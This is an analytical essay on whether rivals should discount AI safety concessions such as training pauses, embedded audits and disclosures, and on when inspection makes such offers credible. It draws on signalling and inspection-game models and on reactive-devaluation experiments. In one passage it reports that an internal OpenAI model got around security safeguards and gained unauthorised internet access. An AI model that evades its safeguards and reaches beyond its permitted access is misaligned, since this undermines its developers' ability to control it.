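# Whether rivals discount each other's AI safety concessions, and when verification reduces the discount

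## What it means to discount a rival's concession

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company wanted stronger protection for the model and more work on aligning it with human values, and that no incident had prompted the delay. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a South Korean commentary on the essay in which Amodei made his case, concluded that his proposals looked more like an attempt to remove rivals than goodwill towards humanity.

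Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level, have offered to slow down, give outsiders access and publish their failures. Governments have begun to offer each other channels for reporting AI incidents. The recipients are often competitors, and they often discount an offer because it comes from a rival. People disagree about how much of that reaction is prejudice and how much is good sense, and about whether an outside check on the offer would change it.

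### Discounting and reactive devaluation

A concession is a restraint or an opening that one party offers and that a rival would value if it were real. For example, a developer might hold back a training run or admit inspectors. A promise to ship a better product sooner is not a concession, because a rival would not want it even if it were made in good faith.

Discounting a concession means valuing it below its stated terms because of who offers it, whether or not the lower valuation is justified. A recipient can discount an offer heavily and still accept it if the remaining value is worth having.

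Reactive devaluation, in the strict sense, is only the part of discounting that occurs because the offerer is an opponent and that exceeds the discount a careful reader would apply knowing the source. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea in 1988, and Ross later wrote a chapter on it, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). Writers often apply the term to any drop in how people value an offer once they learn that it comes from an antagonist. That usage is too broad for judging whether a recipient has made a mistake, because the offerer's identity is itself evidence about the offer. An opponent knows its own plans, picks terms it can live with, and has a record.

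Suppose a competitor offers a six-week pause that a company would value at 100 if a neutral party offered it on the same terms. A careful reader with no stake in the matter would value the competitor's offer at 60, based on the competitor's interests and past conduct, but the company acts as though it were worth 35. The company's discount is therefore 65. A discount of 40 would be sound inference, and the other 25 is reactive devaluation if hostility to the competitor produced it.

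*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) compares the many senses in which psychologists use the word "bias". In everyday speech it means a lack of impartiality. In research on judgment and decision-making it means a systematic departure from a standard of correct reasoning, usually probability theory, so showing bias in this sense requires a standard to measure against. Experimenters in the 1960s had such a standard when they showed people coloured chips drawn from one of two bags, one with 60% red chips and the other with 40%, and asked how likely it was that the chips came from a particular bag. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact answer, so the experimenters could measure how far each participant strayed from it. No such proportions are known for a rival's pause, so two careful readers with different experience of the same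 company may reach different estimates without either being biased.

Hahn and Harris also describe what researchers called conservatism, a tendency to change one's beliefs too little in response to any evidence. A conservative recipient undervalues reassurance from rivals and friends alike, so this error does not come from hostility.

Much of the public scepticism about AI companies is inferred from their interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) granted that the concern might be genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race its chief executive wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone could make the same argument about any company in that position. A rough test is therefore whether the discount stays the same when the company's name changes but its interests and record do not. If the discount shrinks,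 something other than inference contributed to it.

The distinction matters in practice because advice to trust more is dangerous to a recipient whose doubts are well founded, while excessive doubts make both sides miss agreements that each would have preferred to none. Evidence that the offerer kept its word should reduce the discount that rests on inference, since it addresses the recipient's doubt. Experiments are needed to test whether it also reduces reactive devaluation.

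### Four questions about an offer

A recipient may doubt a concession in four ways.

- *Was it done?* Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day on which training starts.
- *Did it cost anything?* A developer whose new data centre is running late gives up nothing by describing the wait as a safety pause.
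- *Whom does it favour?* David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a proposed threshold for safety rules would burden small developers more than established ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).
- *Will it last?* Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the fourth tier of its safety rules by the time its models reached the third, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that a later revision had dropped the promise in that form.

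The answers to these questions can differ. A company may really pause and give up nothing, or it may give up a lot and still benefit from proposing the pause, provided its rivals have to pause too. Sacks was objecting only to the legislation that Anthropic wants. His charge was regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they bind, usually by keeping competitors out. The six-week delay binds only Anthropic. However, Amodei presented the delay and the proposed law in the same essay, so a reader who distrusts the law has some reason to look harder at the delay.

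How much Anthropic sacrificed is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where, as Mathur reported, a few months often separate the leading American companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term sacrifice, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are not obvious. A rival can learn little from a forced sacrifice about what the company will do when it has a choice.

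Verification is a procedure that lets someone other than the offerer establish whether the concession was carried out. For example, if a company promised not to begin a large training run before January, an inspector with access to its computing records might confirm that it kept the promise.

Verification can only partly assure a rival that a concession will last. Repeated inspections would reveal whether a company had ended a concession early, making it harder to abandon quietly, but an inspector who can only observe cannot make the company keep it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Because the company chose the length itself, it could also shorten the delay. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace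 the Frontier?*, makes a related criticism of outside monitors invited in by a company, arguing that banking regulators are effective because serious government penalties back them. A third-party commitment is a promise that is checked, reported on or enforced by a body neither side controls, so its strength may depend on which of those things the body can do.

Verification should do little to resolve the remaining two doubts, which are how much the company gave up by pausing and whom the pause favours. Judging what the company gave up requires knowing what it would have done otherwise. Dated internal plans would be some evidence of that, though the company wrote them. Whom the pause favours depends on where the rivals stand, and an inspector inside one company learns little about that.

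This division of labour is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong. Because inspection can leak secrets and expose embarrassing facts, consenting to it may itself be a costly signal, an act that an insincere party would find too damaging to imitate. A rival could then learn something about the offerer's motives before the inspector had found anything. The hypothesis could also be wrong if recipients who dislike the offerer move on to another doubt once an inspector has settled the first.

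### Pauses, audits and disclosures

The order in which a company builds a model helps show what it gives up in a pause. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports Amodei's 2024 description of the process. The company first pre-trains the model on a very large body of data, which can take months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips. It then fine-tunes the model, partly by having people score its answers and adjusting it accordingly. After internal and external safety tests, the company can use the model in its own projects, sell it to customers, or both.

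A pause is a decision to hold back at one of these points, and it matters which. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* lists several holds that Anthropic described at the same time: on pre-training its next model, on launching some models it had already built, and on the full internal use of an advanced one. Smaller-scale research and development continued. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A company can keep one of these promises and break another, so "Anthropic has paused" would be a poor description of what the company was doing.

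Outsiders can see very little of a pause. They can tell that a release is late only if the company had named a date, and even then they cannot tell why. In 2024 Amodei stopped giving a date for Claude Opus 3.5, which Anthropic had first planned to release that year. The Decoder attributed this to a wider run of delays across the industry, at a time when other developers were reportedly getting disappointing results. To an outsider, a company that is holding back a model for safety looks much like one whose model is not working yet. A postponed training run is even harder to see, because there is no product yet to be late.

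The reason for a pause also matters. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts Anthropic's delay, which Amodei called proactive, with OpenAI's delay in September, which came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A rival may reasonably treat a delay that follows such an incident as repair work the company would have had to do anyway.

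An audit is an examination of a company's models or safety practices by outsiders. Audits differ mostly in access, ranging from testers who put questions to a finished model to embedded evaluators, who have continuing, employee-like access inside the company. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of them.

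The public sees the auditor's report, and sometimes only part of it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported in November. Tech Trenches complains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a weakness. A company can also end an audit that it invited, and the auditor cannot block a release. Under the law that Amodei proposes, government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models with or without the company's consent, and regulators could block a release.

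A disclosure is information that a company publishes but could have kept private, such as an incident report, a risk assessment or the result of an internal measurement. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, by its own account. Outsiders cannot inspect those issues or count the ones that remain, just as they cannot see what an incident report omits.

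A sceptic has more reason to believe a company's statement in a prospectus than one in a chief executive's blog post. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, as a risk to the business. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blog's author, a critic of the company, accepts that something really was delayed.

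### Who makes the offers, and to whom

Rival developers compete for customers, investors and staff, so each has a commercial reason to wonder whether another's restraint is a trap. Regulators and other officials, who don't compete with them, may want the restraint but still suspect that a voluntary promise is meant to prevent a binding rule, or that a company asking for rules hopes to write them. Developers can be just as wary of officials, for example when a government promises to use incident reports only for learning, not punishment.

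When the rivals are states, the stakes include military power. Amodei proposes that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, which limit the American technology that may be sold abroad. A Chinese official has an obvious reason to question whether that combination favours the United States. An American official may ask how anyone would know that a Chinese laboratory had stopped work.

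The same concession can be worth different amounts to different recipients, even if all of them believe it. Amodei generally puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only about a ninth of a twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. A Chinese developer that is unmoved by the delay may therefore believe the offer and consider it small, rather than be discounting it.

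### What the different kinds of evidence can contribute

Formal models can supply a benchmark that real disputes lack. Given a recipient's beliefs about an offerer and its stakes in the outcome, a model can show how much the recipient should value the offer and how an inspection should change that value. It cannot show that real people or governments reason this way.

Experiments can measure how much people discount a proposal because of its source. In one design, researchers show people the same proposal under different names, so any difference in their ratings must come from the source. Because the source carries information, this difference measures discounting as a whole, and isolating reactive devaluation takes further steps. Other experiments vary whether a promise requires a sacrifice, whether someone enforces it or whether an auditor checks it. These come closest to testing when verification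 reduces the discount, though with far less at stake than in a race between companies or states.

Arms control provides evidence from high-stakes cases. Governments have made offers to armed opponents with and without inspection, and historians can often compare what officials said in public with what they wrote in private. But the cases are few, and they differ in many ways besides inspection. Governments that accept inspectors may also be the ones that already meant to comply, so their compliance may be wrongly attributed to inspection.

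The AI record of 2025 and 2026 involves actual AI rivals and the safety concessions they offered, but it is short and consists mostly of public statements. A competitor who privately believes a rival's pause is genuine may still belittle it in public, so a hostile reaction does not reliably show that the competitor places little value on the pause. Technical work on monitoring examines which AI promises could be checked, but not how rivals would judge the results. No known experiment has tested reactions to AI safety concessions specifically, so conclusions about them rest on the AI cases and on analogies with other fields.

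## Theory: when a rational rival should discount an offer, and what inspection changes

How much a rational recipient should discount a rival's offer depends on what the recipient already believed about the rival's sincerity and how likely an insincere rival would be to make the same offer. A model with two types of offerer shows how these factors combine. Sincere parties intend to carry out the concession, while opportunists intend to take whatever the recipient gives in return and carry on as before. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real company or government.

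### What the offer itself reveals

Before hearing the offer, the recipient believes with probability p that the offerer is sincere. Sincere parties always make the offer, and opportunists make it with probability q. Bayes' rule then gives the recipient's belief after an offer:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 0.3, so 30 of every 100 possible offerers are sincere. If all 70 opportunists make the offer too (q = 1), the recipient hears 100 offers, 30 of them sincere, and its belief that the offerer is sincere stays at 0.30. If only a fifth of the opportunists make it (q = 0.2), it hears 30 sincere offers and 14 insincere ones, and its belief rises to 0.68.

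In both cases, the recipient starts out equally suspicious and reasons correctly. If a late data centre would have forced the wait anyway, q is close to 1, and a rival is right to give the announced pause little weight.

Whether to respond is a separate decision. Suppose the recipient would gain g by answering a genuine concession in kind and lose l by answering a false one. Answering in kind is worthwhile if the recipient's belief that the concession is genuine exceeds l / (g + l). With g and l both at 10, the threshold is 0.5, and a belief of 0.30 is too low. If g rises to 30, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the same belief is enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, relies on this relation. The more states gain from cooperating instead of racing, the less certain each has to be about the other, so verification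 does not have to be perfect. Two recipients with the same opinion of a company may therefore give it opposite answers, because one has more to lose.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The value of q depends on what an opportunist stands to gain by making the offer. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, where the receiver's decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. For example, a developer that knows when its next model will be ready might say only "next year". The receiver benefits more from the exchange when the two sides' preferences are more similar. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's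 lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, talk can reveal everything when the two sides' interests are identical and conveys nothing useful when they are directly opposed. Rival AI developers fall in between, since a disaster would hurt them all but only one of them can win a given customer.

A sincere party can be more convincing than talk alone would make it if it does something that an opportunist would not copy. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when this is possible, using the example of an employer who cannot observe how productive job applicants are. One group of applicants produces 1 and the other produces 2. Education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y* and 1 to everyone else.

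A less productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education doesn't raise productivity in this example. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

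A concession can therefore be expensive without being a costly signal. A six-week delay, for example, may lose a sincere developer and an insincere one the same revenue. A rival can use the delay to tell them apart only if the sincere developer values something about it that the insincere one does not, such as a lower risk of releasing a dangerous model, or if the delay would do more damage to the insincere developer's plans.

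Spence's example also shows how demanding more proof than necessary hurts honest applicants. If the employer requires an education level of 1.1, a more productive applicant keeps 1.45 after paying for it. If the employer requires 1.9, the applicant keeps only 1.05, and the employer learns nothing more, because the lower requirement already deterred the less productive group. Similarly, a recipient that keeps raising its demands may burden a sincere rival without learning anything more about its sincerity.

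### Reassurance between distrustful states

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied costly signals to states that fear each other. The cost in his theory is the risk that the other side will exploit a state's restraint. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states would. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, concluded that even states that strongly mistrust each other can do this, provided they are in fact trustworthy. He also argued that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

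*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) turned Kydd's model into a two-round laboratory game whose payoffs can be used to calculate how large a first concession should be. In the second round, a benign player earns $1 from mutual cooperation and 67 cents from exploiting a cooperative counterpart. For a hostile player, these amounts are reversed. Both types earn 33 cents from mutual defection and nothing from cooperating with a defector. First-round payoffs are the same amounts multiplied by a number that represents the stakes.

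Suppose one player in three is benign. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up 33 cents times the stakes. In return, that player has a one-in-three chance of fooling a benign counterpart into cooperating in the second round, which pays $1 instead of 33 cents. That chance is worth about 22 cents, so a hostile player loses money by pretending once the stakes exceed two-thirds.

A benign player who cooperates in the first round also expects to lose about 11 cents times the stakes, because two counterparts in three are hostile. But the player expects to gain 22 cents in the second round by finding another benign player and cooperating, so cooperating in the first round is worthwhile if the stakes are below 2. When the stakes are between two-thirds and 2, only benign players cooperate, so a single cooperative move identifies a player as benign.

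A first concession must be large enough that an insincere rival would not imitate it, but small enough that a sincere one would still risk making it. Kydd shows that a range of such concessions exists however low the initial trust, although a more distrustful pair must begin with smaller stakes. On this account, a rival may be right to dismiss a small concession and still have reason to propose a somewhat larger one.

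### How inspection deters a bluff

Inspection can make an offer more credible even before any inspector has reported, because it changes what an opportunist expects to gain. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the mathematical study of such situations to 1960s work on arms control, which later researchers extended to auditing and environmental rules.

Let d be the probability that an inspector detects a bluff. An opportunist gains b from an undetected bluff and loses F if the inspector catches it. On average the bluff earns (1 − d)b − dF, which is positive only if

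d < b / (b + F)

With b at 10 and F at 30, the threshold is 0.25, so an inspector who catches three bluffs in ten would deter this opportunist. But if nobody acts on the inspector's finding, F is zero and the threshold rises to 1, so any chance of escaping detection makes the bluff worthwhile.

The formula assumes that the inspector catches the bluff before the opportunist can profit from it. If the finding comes too late, the opportunist keeps b even if caught, and the bluff earns b − dF. The threshold then rises from 0.25 to b/F, or 0.33, and if F is smaller than b, even certain detection does not deter the bluff. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies inspections with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose.

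*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose whether to pause or advance an AI programme. Both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual advance, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance. Monitoring can change this, though the difference in value between mutual restraint and an open race limits what each government will give up for it. The timing of detection also matters. If a violator cares less about later losses, or if a catastrophe might come before detection, late detection deters it less and more monitoring is needed.

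A single value of d can hide weak points in an inspection system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a system's overall detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would detect 90% of forbidden training runs at declared data centres but only 20% at undeclared ones. An opportunist who can use an undeclared site faces a d of about 0.2, which makes bluffing worthwhile when b is 10 and F is 30. This estimate is too pessimistic if the undeclared route is very expensive or impractical.

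If every opportunist had the same b and F and knew that d was 0.5, none would bluff, so q would be zero and the offer alone would prove that the offerer was sincere. Real opportunists have different stakes and may misjudge the inspector, so the prospect of inspection should lower q, but not to zero.

### When the recipient doubts the inspector

Suppose now that all opportunists make the offer anyway, perhaps because they have little to lose if the bluff fails. The inspector never accuses a party that has complied. The recipient believes with probability s that the inspector is honest and otherwise expects a report of compliance whatever the facts. An opportunist then receives a clean report with probability 1 − sd, and the recipient's belief after a clean report is

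p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − sd))

With p at 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Probability that the inspector is honest (s) | Belief after a clean report if d = 0.9 | Belief after a clean report if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A clean report raises the recipient's belief from 0.30 to 0.81 if the recipient trusts the inspector, but only to 0.37 if the recipient thinks the inspector is just 30% likely to be honest. Giving the doubted inspector perfect instruments would add only one percentage point. A second clean report from the same inspector would also raise belief only to 0.38, because a dishonest inspector would sign the second report as readily as the first. Adding a clean report from another inspector, equally doubted but unconnected to the first, would raise it to 0.45. The same formula applies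 to an auditor who depends on the audited firm for fees and to an AI evaluator whose independence a rival disputes.

The report should also change the recipient's opinion of the inspector. The recipient began by thinking that most offerers were opportunists, so it expected an honest inspector to find a violation in 63% of cases. After a clean report, its estimate of the probability that the inspector is honest should fall from 0.30 to 0.14. A rival with these starting beliefs is reasoning correctly if it responds to a favourable audit by challenging the auditor's honesty, even though it may appear unwilling to accept any evidence. A recipient that had been 90% sure of the inspector should still be 77% sure after the clean report, so it would have to explain a sudden loss of confidence.

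In this model, a report of a violation is conclusive even if the rival distrusts the inspector, because a dishonest inspector never reports one. Real inspectors make mistakes, and one with a grudge against the offerer could invent a violation, but an inspector close to the offerer should still be more persuasive when the finding is unfavourable.

### When an honest offer favours the offerer

A recipient that is certain the offerer will keep its word may still have good reason to refuse, because the offerer chose which concession to propose and when.

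Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 100. The leader's research has stalled and the follower is catching up, so the leader has only a 60% chance of winning and the follower has 40%. The leader proposes a freeze that both sides would fully comply with. By preserving the leader's current advantage, the freeze would raise its chance of winning to 75% and lower the follower's to 25%. It would also reduce the risk of an accident, which is worth 5 to each developer. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 60 to 80, while the follower's would fall from 40 to 30. Inspection would not make the freeze any better for the follower, because these figures already assume full compliance.

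The follower may not know that the leader has stalled. Suppose it thinks the leader is equally likely to be speeding up, and that if so, the follower would have only a 10% chance without a freeze. A freeze would then raise the follower from 10 to 30 and lower the leader from 90 to 80. Before any proposal, the follower should value a freeze at +5, the average of a loss of 10 and a gain of 20. But a leader that cares only about its own position proposes a freeze only when it has stalled, so once the follower hears the proposal, it should lower its estimate from +5 to −10.

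The follower's turn against the freeze after the leader proposes it is entirely sound inference, though to an observer it would look like reactive devaluation. The leader's motives matter even though nobody doubts that it will comply. If there were a 30% chance that the leader would propose a freeze for safety's sake whether or not it had stalled, the follower should value the proposal at about −3 instead of −10. If that chance were above 50%, the follower should accept.

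Different terms could fix such an offer, but inspection does not. The freeze creates a total gain of 10 for the two developers, so the leader could give the follower something worth 15, such as a longer pause on its own side, and both would be better off. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes advantage as one of governments' three purposes in arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and argues that each can reasonably be expected to reduce the chance of war. An offer can therefore benefit the offerer without harming the recipient, so the follower has to compare the terms with what would happen if it refused.

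### When inspection reveals too much

Rivals often fail to agree on inspection, which is puzzling if it makes bluffing unprofitable. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one of which can secretly invest in arms. The other can offer it a better settlement in return for restraint, or respond with a costly measure such as an arms build-up or war.

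A deal has to meet two requirements. Under what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating that the inspected state prefers to comply and receive the reward. Under the security requirement, inspections must not reveal so much about that state's military that its rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If transparency requires a detection probability of at least 0.5, but inspections that achieve 0.4 already show the rival how to attack successfully, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

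Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Monitoring could be imperfect, because the inspected state would be better off complying than having no deal. This result assumes that inspections cost nothing to run and that inspectors never raise false alarms. Still, it is a reason to examine what else inspectors would learn, not only whether they can catch a cheat.

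The severity of the trade-off depends on what the parties want to limit. A ban on producing fissile material, the fuel for nuclear weapons, would involve a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning existing material into weapons might require inspections at many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as tests of conventional explosives. The trade-off is also worse for a secretive state whose armed forces own the sites than for a state with a free press and civilian operators. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a further difficulty, which is that states may want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

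This problem is acute for AI data centres, because the computers that could run a forbidden training job may also hold a company's most valuable commercial secrets. Some restraint may be visible from outside. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would need data centre construction on a scale that other states could easily observe with their own intelligence systems. That would allow what Coe and Vaynman call a "closed" deal, in which the monitored side admits no inspectors. But other states can't tell what a data centre is running just by seeing that it exists.

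The trade-off also affects what a recipient should conclude when an offerer refuses inspection. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which a party can say anything, with verifiable disclosure, in which it can withhold information but cannot lie. Under verifiable disclosure, silence looks suspicious if honest parties have nothing to lose by speaking. If all sincere parties accepted inspection, a refusal would prove that the offerer was an opportunist.

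Suppose instead that 40% of sincere parties refuse inspection to protect their secrets, and 90% of opportunists refuse. If p is 0.3, a refusal lowers belief in the party's sincerity to 0.16, not to zero. Acceptance raises it to 0.72 before the inspector has examined anything, because opportunists have more to fear from inspection than sincere parties do. A refusal can have motives other than hiding a violation, so it is easy to read too much into one. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide.

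### When the other side misreads the gesture

The discussion so far has assumed that the recipient sees the offer accurately, even if it doubts the motive. A state or company may instead act first and hope that its rival notices and follows. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, call this tacit bargaining, because one side tries to influence the other's choices through its actions rather than through diplomatic exchanges. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would temporarily take half its nuclear forces out of use, for instance by burying missile silos under 20 metres of earth, and invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks. If it did, the arrangement would become permanent.

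Downs and Rocke simulated arms races in which a rival might continue its build-up regardless, match the other side's last move, or reply to a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. They also assumed some bias in perception. They wrote that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, while assuming a smaller one would be historically naive.

Suppose one side removes ten missiles. The other notices only six and cautiously removes three in reply. The first side notices about two of those and removes one more. The exchange has almost stopped after two replies, though neither side wanted it to fail. A formal offer that lists exactly what each side will do, with an inspector to count the missiles removed, could prevent this even if the two sides trusted each other no more than before.

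Whether each side knows about the other's misreading may also matter. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. A plausible reason is that a party can correct a misreading only if it knows the misreading exists.

### What would count as discounting beyond the models

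These models show how a recipient should revise its beliefs, but not what it should believe at the start. Hostility can therefore affect the recipient's values for p, q or s even if its calculation is correct. After an offer that few opportunists would make, a recipient that started with p at 0.3 would raise it to 0.68, while one that started at 0.1 would reach only 0.36. To decide whether 0.1 was reasonable, an outsider would have to examine the offerer's record and interests. The models also divide offerers into two fixed types, whereas a real company may make a promise sincerely and regret it two months later.

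Discounting beyond what the models justify is easier to detect if the recipient states its beliefs in advance. Suppose it says that p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, hears the offer, and then reports a belief of 0.45. Its stated beliefs imply 0.68, so something else has lowered its estimate. That might be hostility or the conservatism that Hahn and Harris describe. The same shortfall after an equally informative offer from a neutral party would point to conservatism.

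Yoder and Haynes came close to such a test by telling their 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, the exact odds that a counterpart was benign. As predicted, benign players' share of the cooperative signals rose with the stakes, from under 60% at the lowest to nearly 85% at the highest, and participants' trust rose more after costlier signals. But the effects were much smaller than in Kydd's model. Even under the best conditions, with high initial trust and moderate stakes, only 54% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round, compared with all of them in the model.

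Some of the shortfall came from excessive pessimism. In situations where a rational benign player should have cooperated first, participants defected 43.4% of the time. In one such situation, cooperating was worth 91 cents on average and defecting 65 cents. Yoder and Haynes found that when a counterpart cooperated, benign players who had defected raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for those who had cooperated. The defectors also guessed the counterpart's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79%.

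Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that risk aversion may explain some of the defections, but it does not explain why the defectors' guesses were less accurate. Hostility to a known rival does not explain this either, since the experimenters paired participants at random and changed the pairs each time. Some people evidently undervalue a cooperative act even from a stranger with whom they have no history, so researchers studying offers from rivals need to compare them with offers from a neutral source before attributing any undervaluation to rivalry.

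## Experiments in which the same offer comes from different sources

In 1986, in the first experiment on reactive devaluation, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and two colleagues asked people on the street in the United States what they thought of a plan for nuclear disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union would each immediately halve their long-range nuclear weapons, then get rid of the rest, along with their shorter-range ones, over roughly fifteen years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had recently proposed this plan. The interviewers told some respondents that it was Gorbachev's, others that it was President Ronald Reagan's, and the rest that it came from a more neutral source, a group of unnamed policy analysts. The researchers analysed only the answers of people who said the plan was new to them.

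Ross reports that 90% of the people who thought the plan was Reagan's judged it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The share was 80% among those who thought analysts had written it and 44% among those who thought Gorbachev had.

Americans' deference to their own president probably explains less than half of the gap of 46 percentage points between the two leaders, because Reagan's name raised the share by only 10 points compared with the analysts, while Gorbachev's lowered it by 36. Respondents may have assumed that the analysts were American, though, in which case part of the 36 points is a preference for compatriots.

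The interviewers asked whom the plan favoured, which is only one of the four questions a recipient may have about a concession, but other doubts could still have affected the answers. For example, someone who expected the Soviet Union to cheat would reasonably say that the plan favoured the Soviet Union, because only the United States would end up disarmed. The researchers did not vary whether inspectors would check the cuts, so nobody knows how many of the 36 points a promise of inspection would have recovered.

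In a 1965 study, Stuart Oskamp asked American university students about similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that they applied a double standard. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, put 50 such actions to 320 first-year students and grouped the actions by which answers tended to go together. Warlike or hostile actions formed the main group for both countries, but the three smaller groups had little in common between the two countries. The students therefore seem to have understood some of the actions differently depending on which country carried them out, since marking every Soviet action down by the same amount would have produced the same groups for both.

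*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) repeated part of Oskamp's study with American and French-Canadian students. Both groups had a double standard, and the Americans' was stronger. People can therefore judge an act by who did it even when their own country isn't one of the two rivals, although Canada was an American ally and its students were hardly neutral. All these students judged acts rather than offers, so they had no reason to consider whether a promise would be kept.

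### A plan on offer and a plan withheld

In the 1980s many Stanford students wanted the university to protest apartheid by selling its shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Stillinger, Ross and their colleagues used the dispute to study how people's opinion of a compromise changes when the other side agrees to it.

The experiment compared two plans, both of which stopped short of full divestment. Under "specific divestment", the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African military or police. Under the "deadline" plan, a committee would monitor events for two years, and the university would then divest fully if the committee was not satisfied with progress in dismantling apartheid. Some students read that the university was about to adopt specific divestment, some that it was about to adopt the deadline plan, and some that it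 was about to adopt neither. All of them then said which plan was the larger concession. Ross reports their answers.

| What students read about the university | Share who ranked specific divestment as the larger concession |
|---|---|
| It was about to adopt the deadline plan | 85% |
| It was not about to adopt either plan | 78% |
| It was about to adopt specific divestment | 69% |

Most students thought specific divestment was the larger concession, regardless of what they had read. But students saw each plan as a smaller concession when the university was ready to grant it than when it was not.

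In a second study, the researchers asked students to rate possible plans before the university announced its decision and again afterwards. The students valued the university's actual plan more highly while it was still hypothetical. This comparison is weaker than the first because other things may have changed between the two surveys, such as campaigners criticising the plan. In the first comparison, students read different versions of the university's intentions but answered under the same conditions, so later events cannot explain the differences in their answers.

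The street survey could not have shown this effect, because each respondent judged one plan under one name, and the researchers could learn only how much the name mattered. In the Stanford experiment, the other party was always the university, and the students had the same grievance against it. The versions differed in whether the university was willing to grant the plan. The experiment therefore resembles a common experience in negotiation, in which one side gets what it asked for and then values it less.

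The two problems may need different remedies. If recipients dislike a plan because Gorbachev's name is on it, a mediator can help by proposing it under her own name. That may not be enough if they think less of a plan because the other side is willing to grant it, since the other side must still agree to the plan before it is useful. By analogy, a critic who has long called for embedded evaluators in AI companies might value them less once a company lets some in, even if a respected research institute drafted the terms.

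### Peace proposals with the names exchanged

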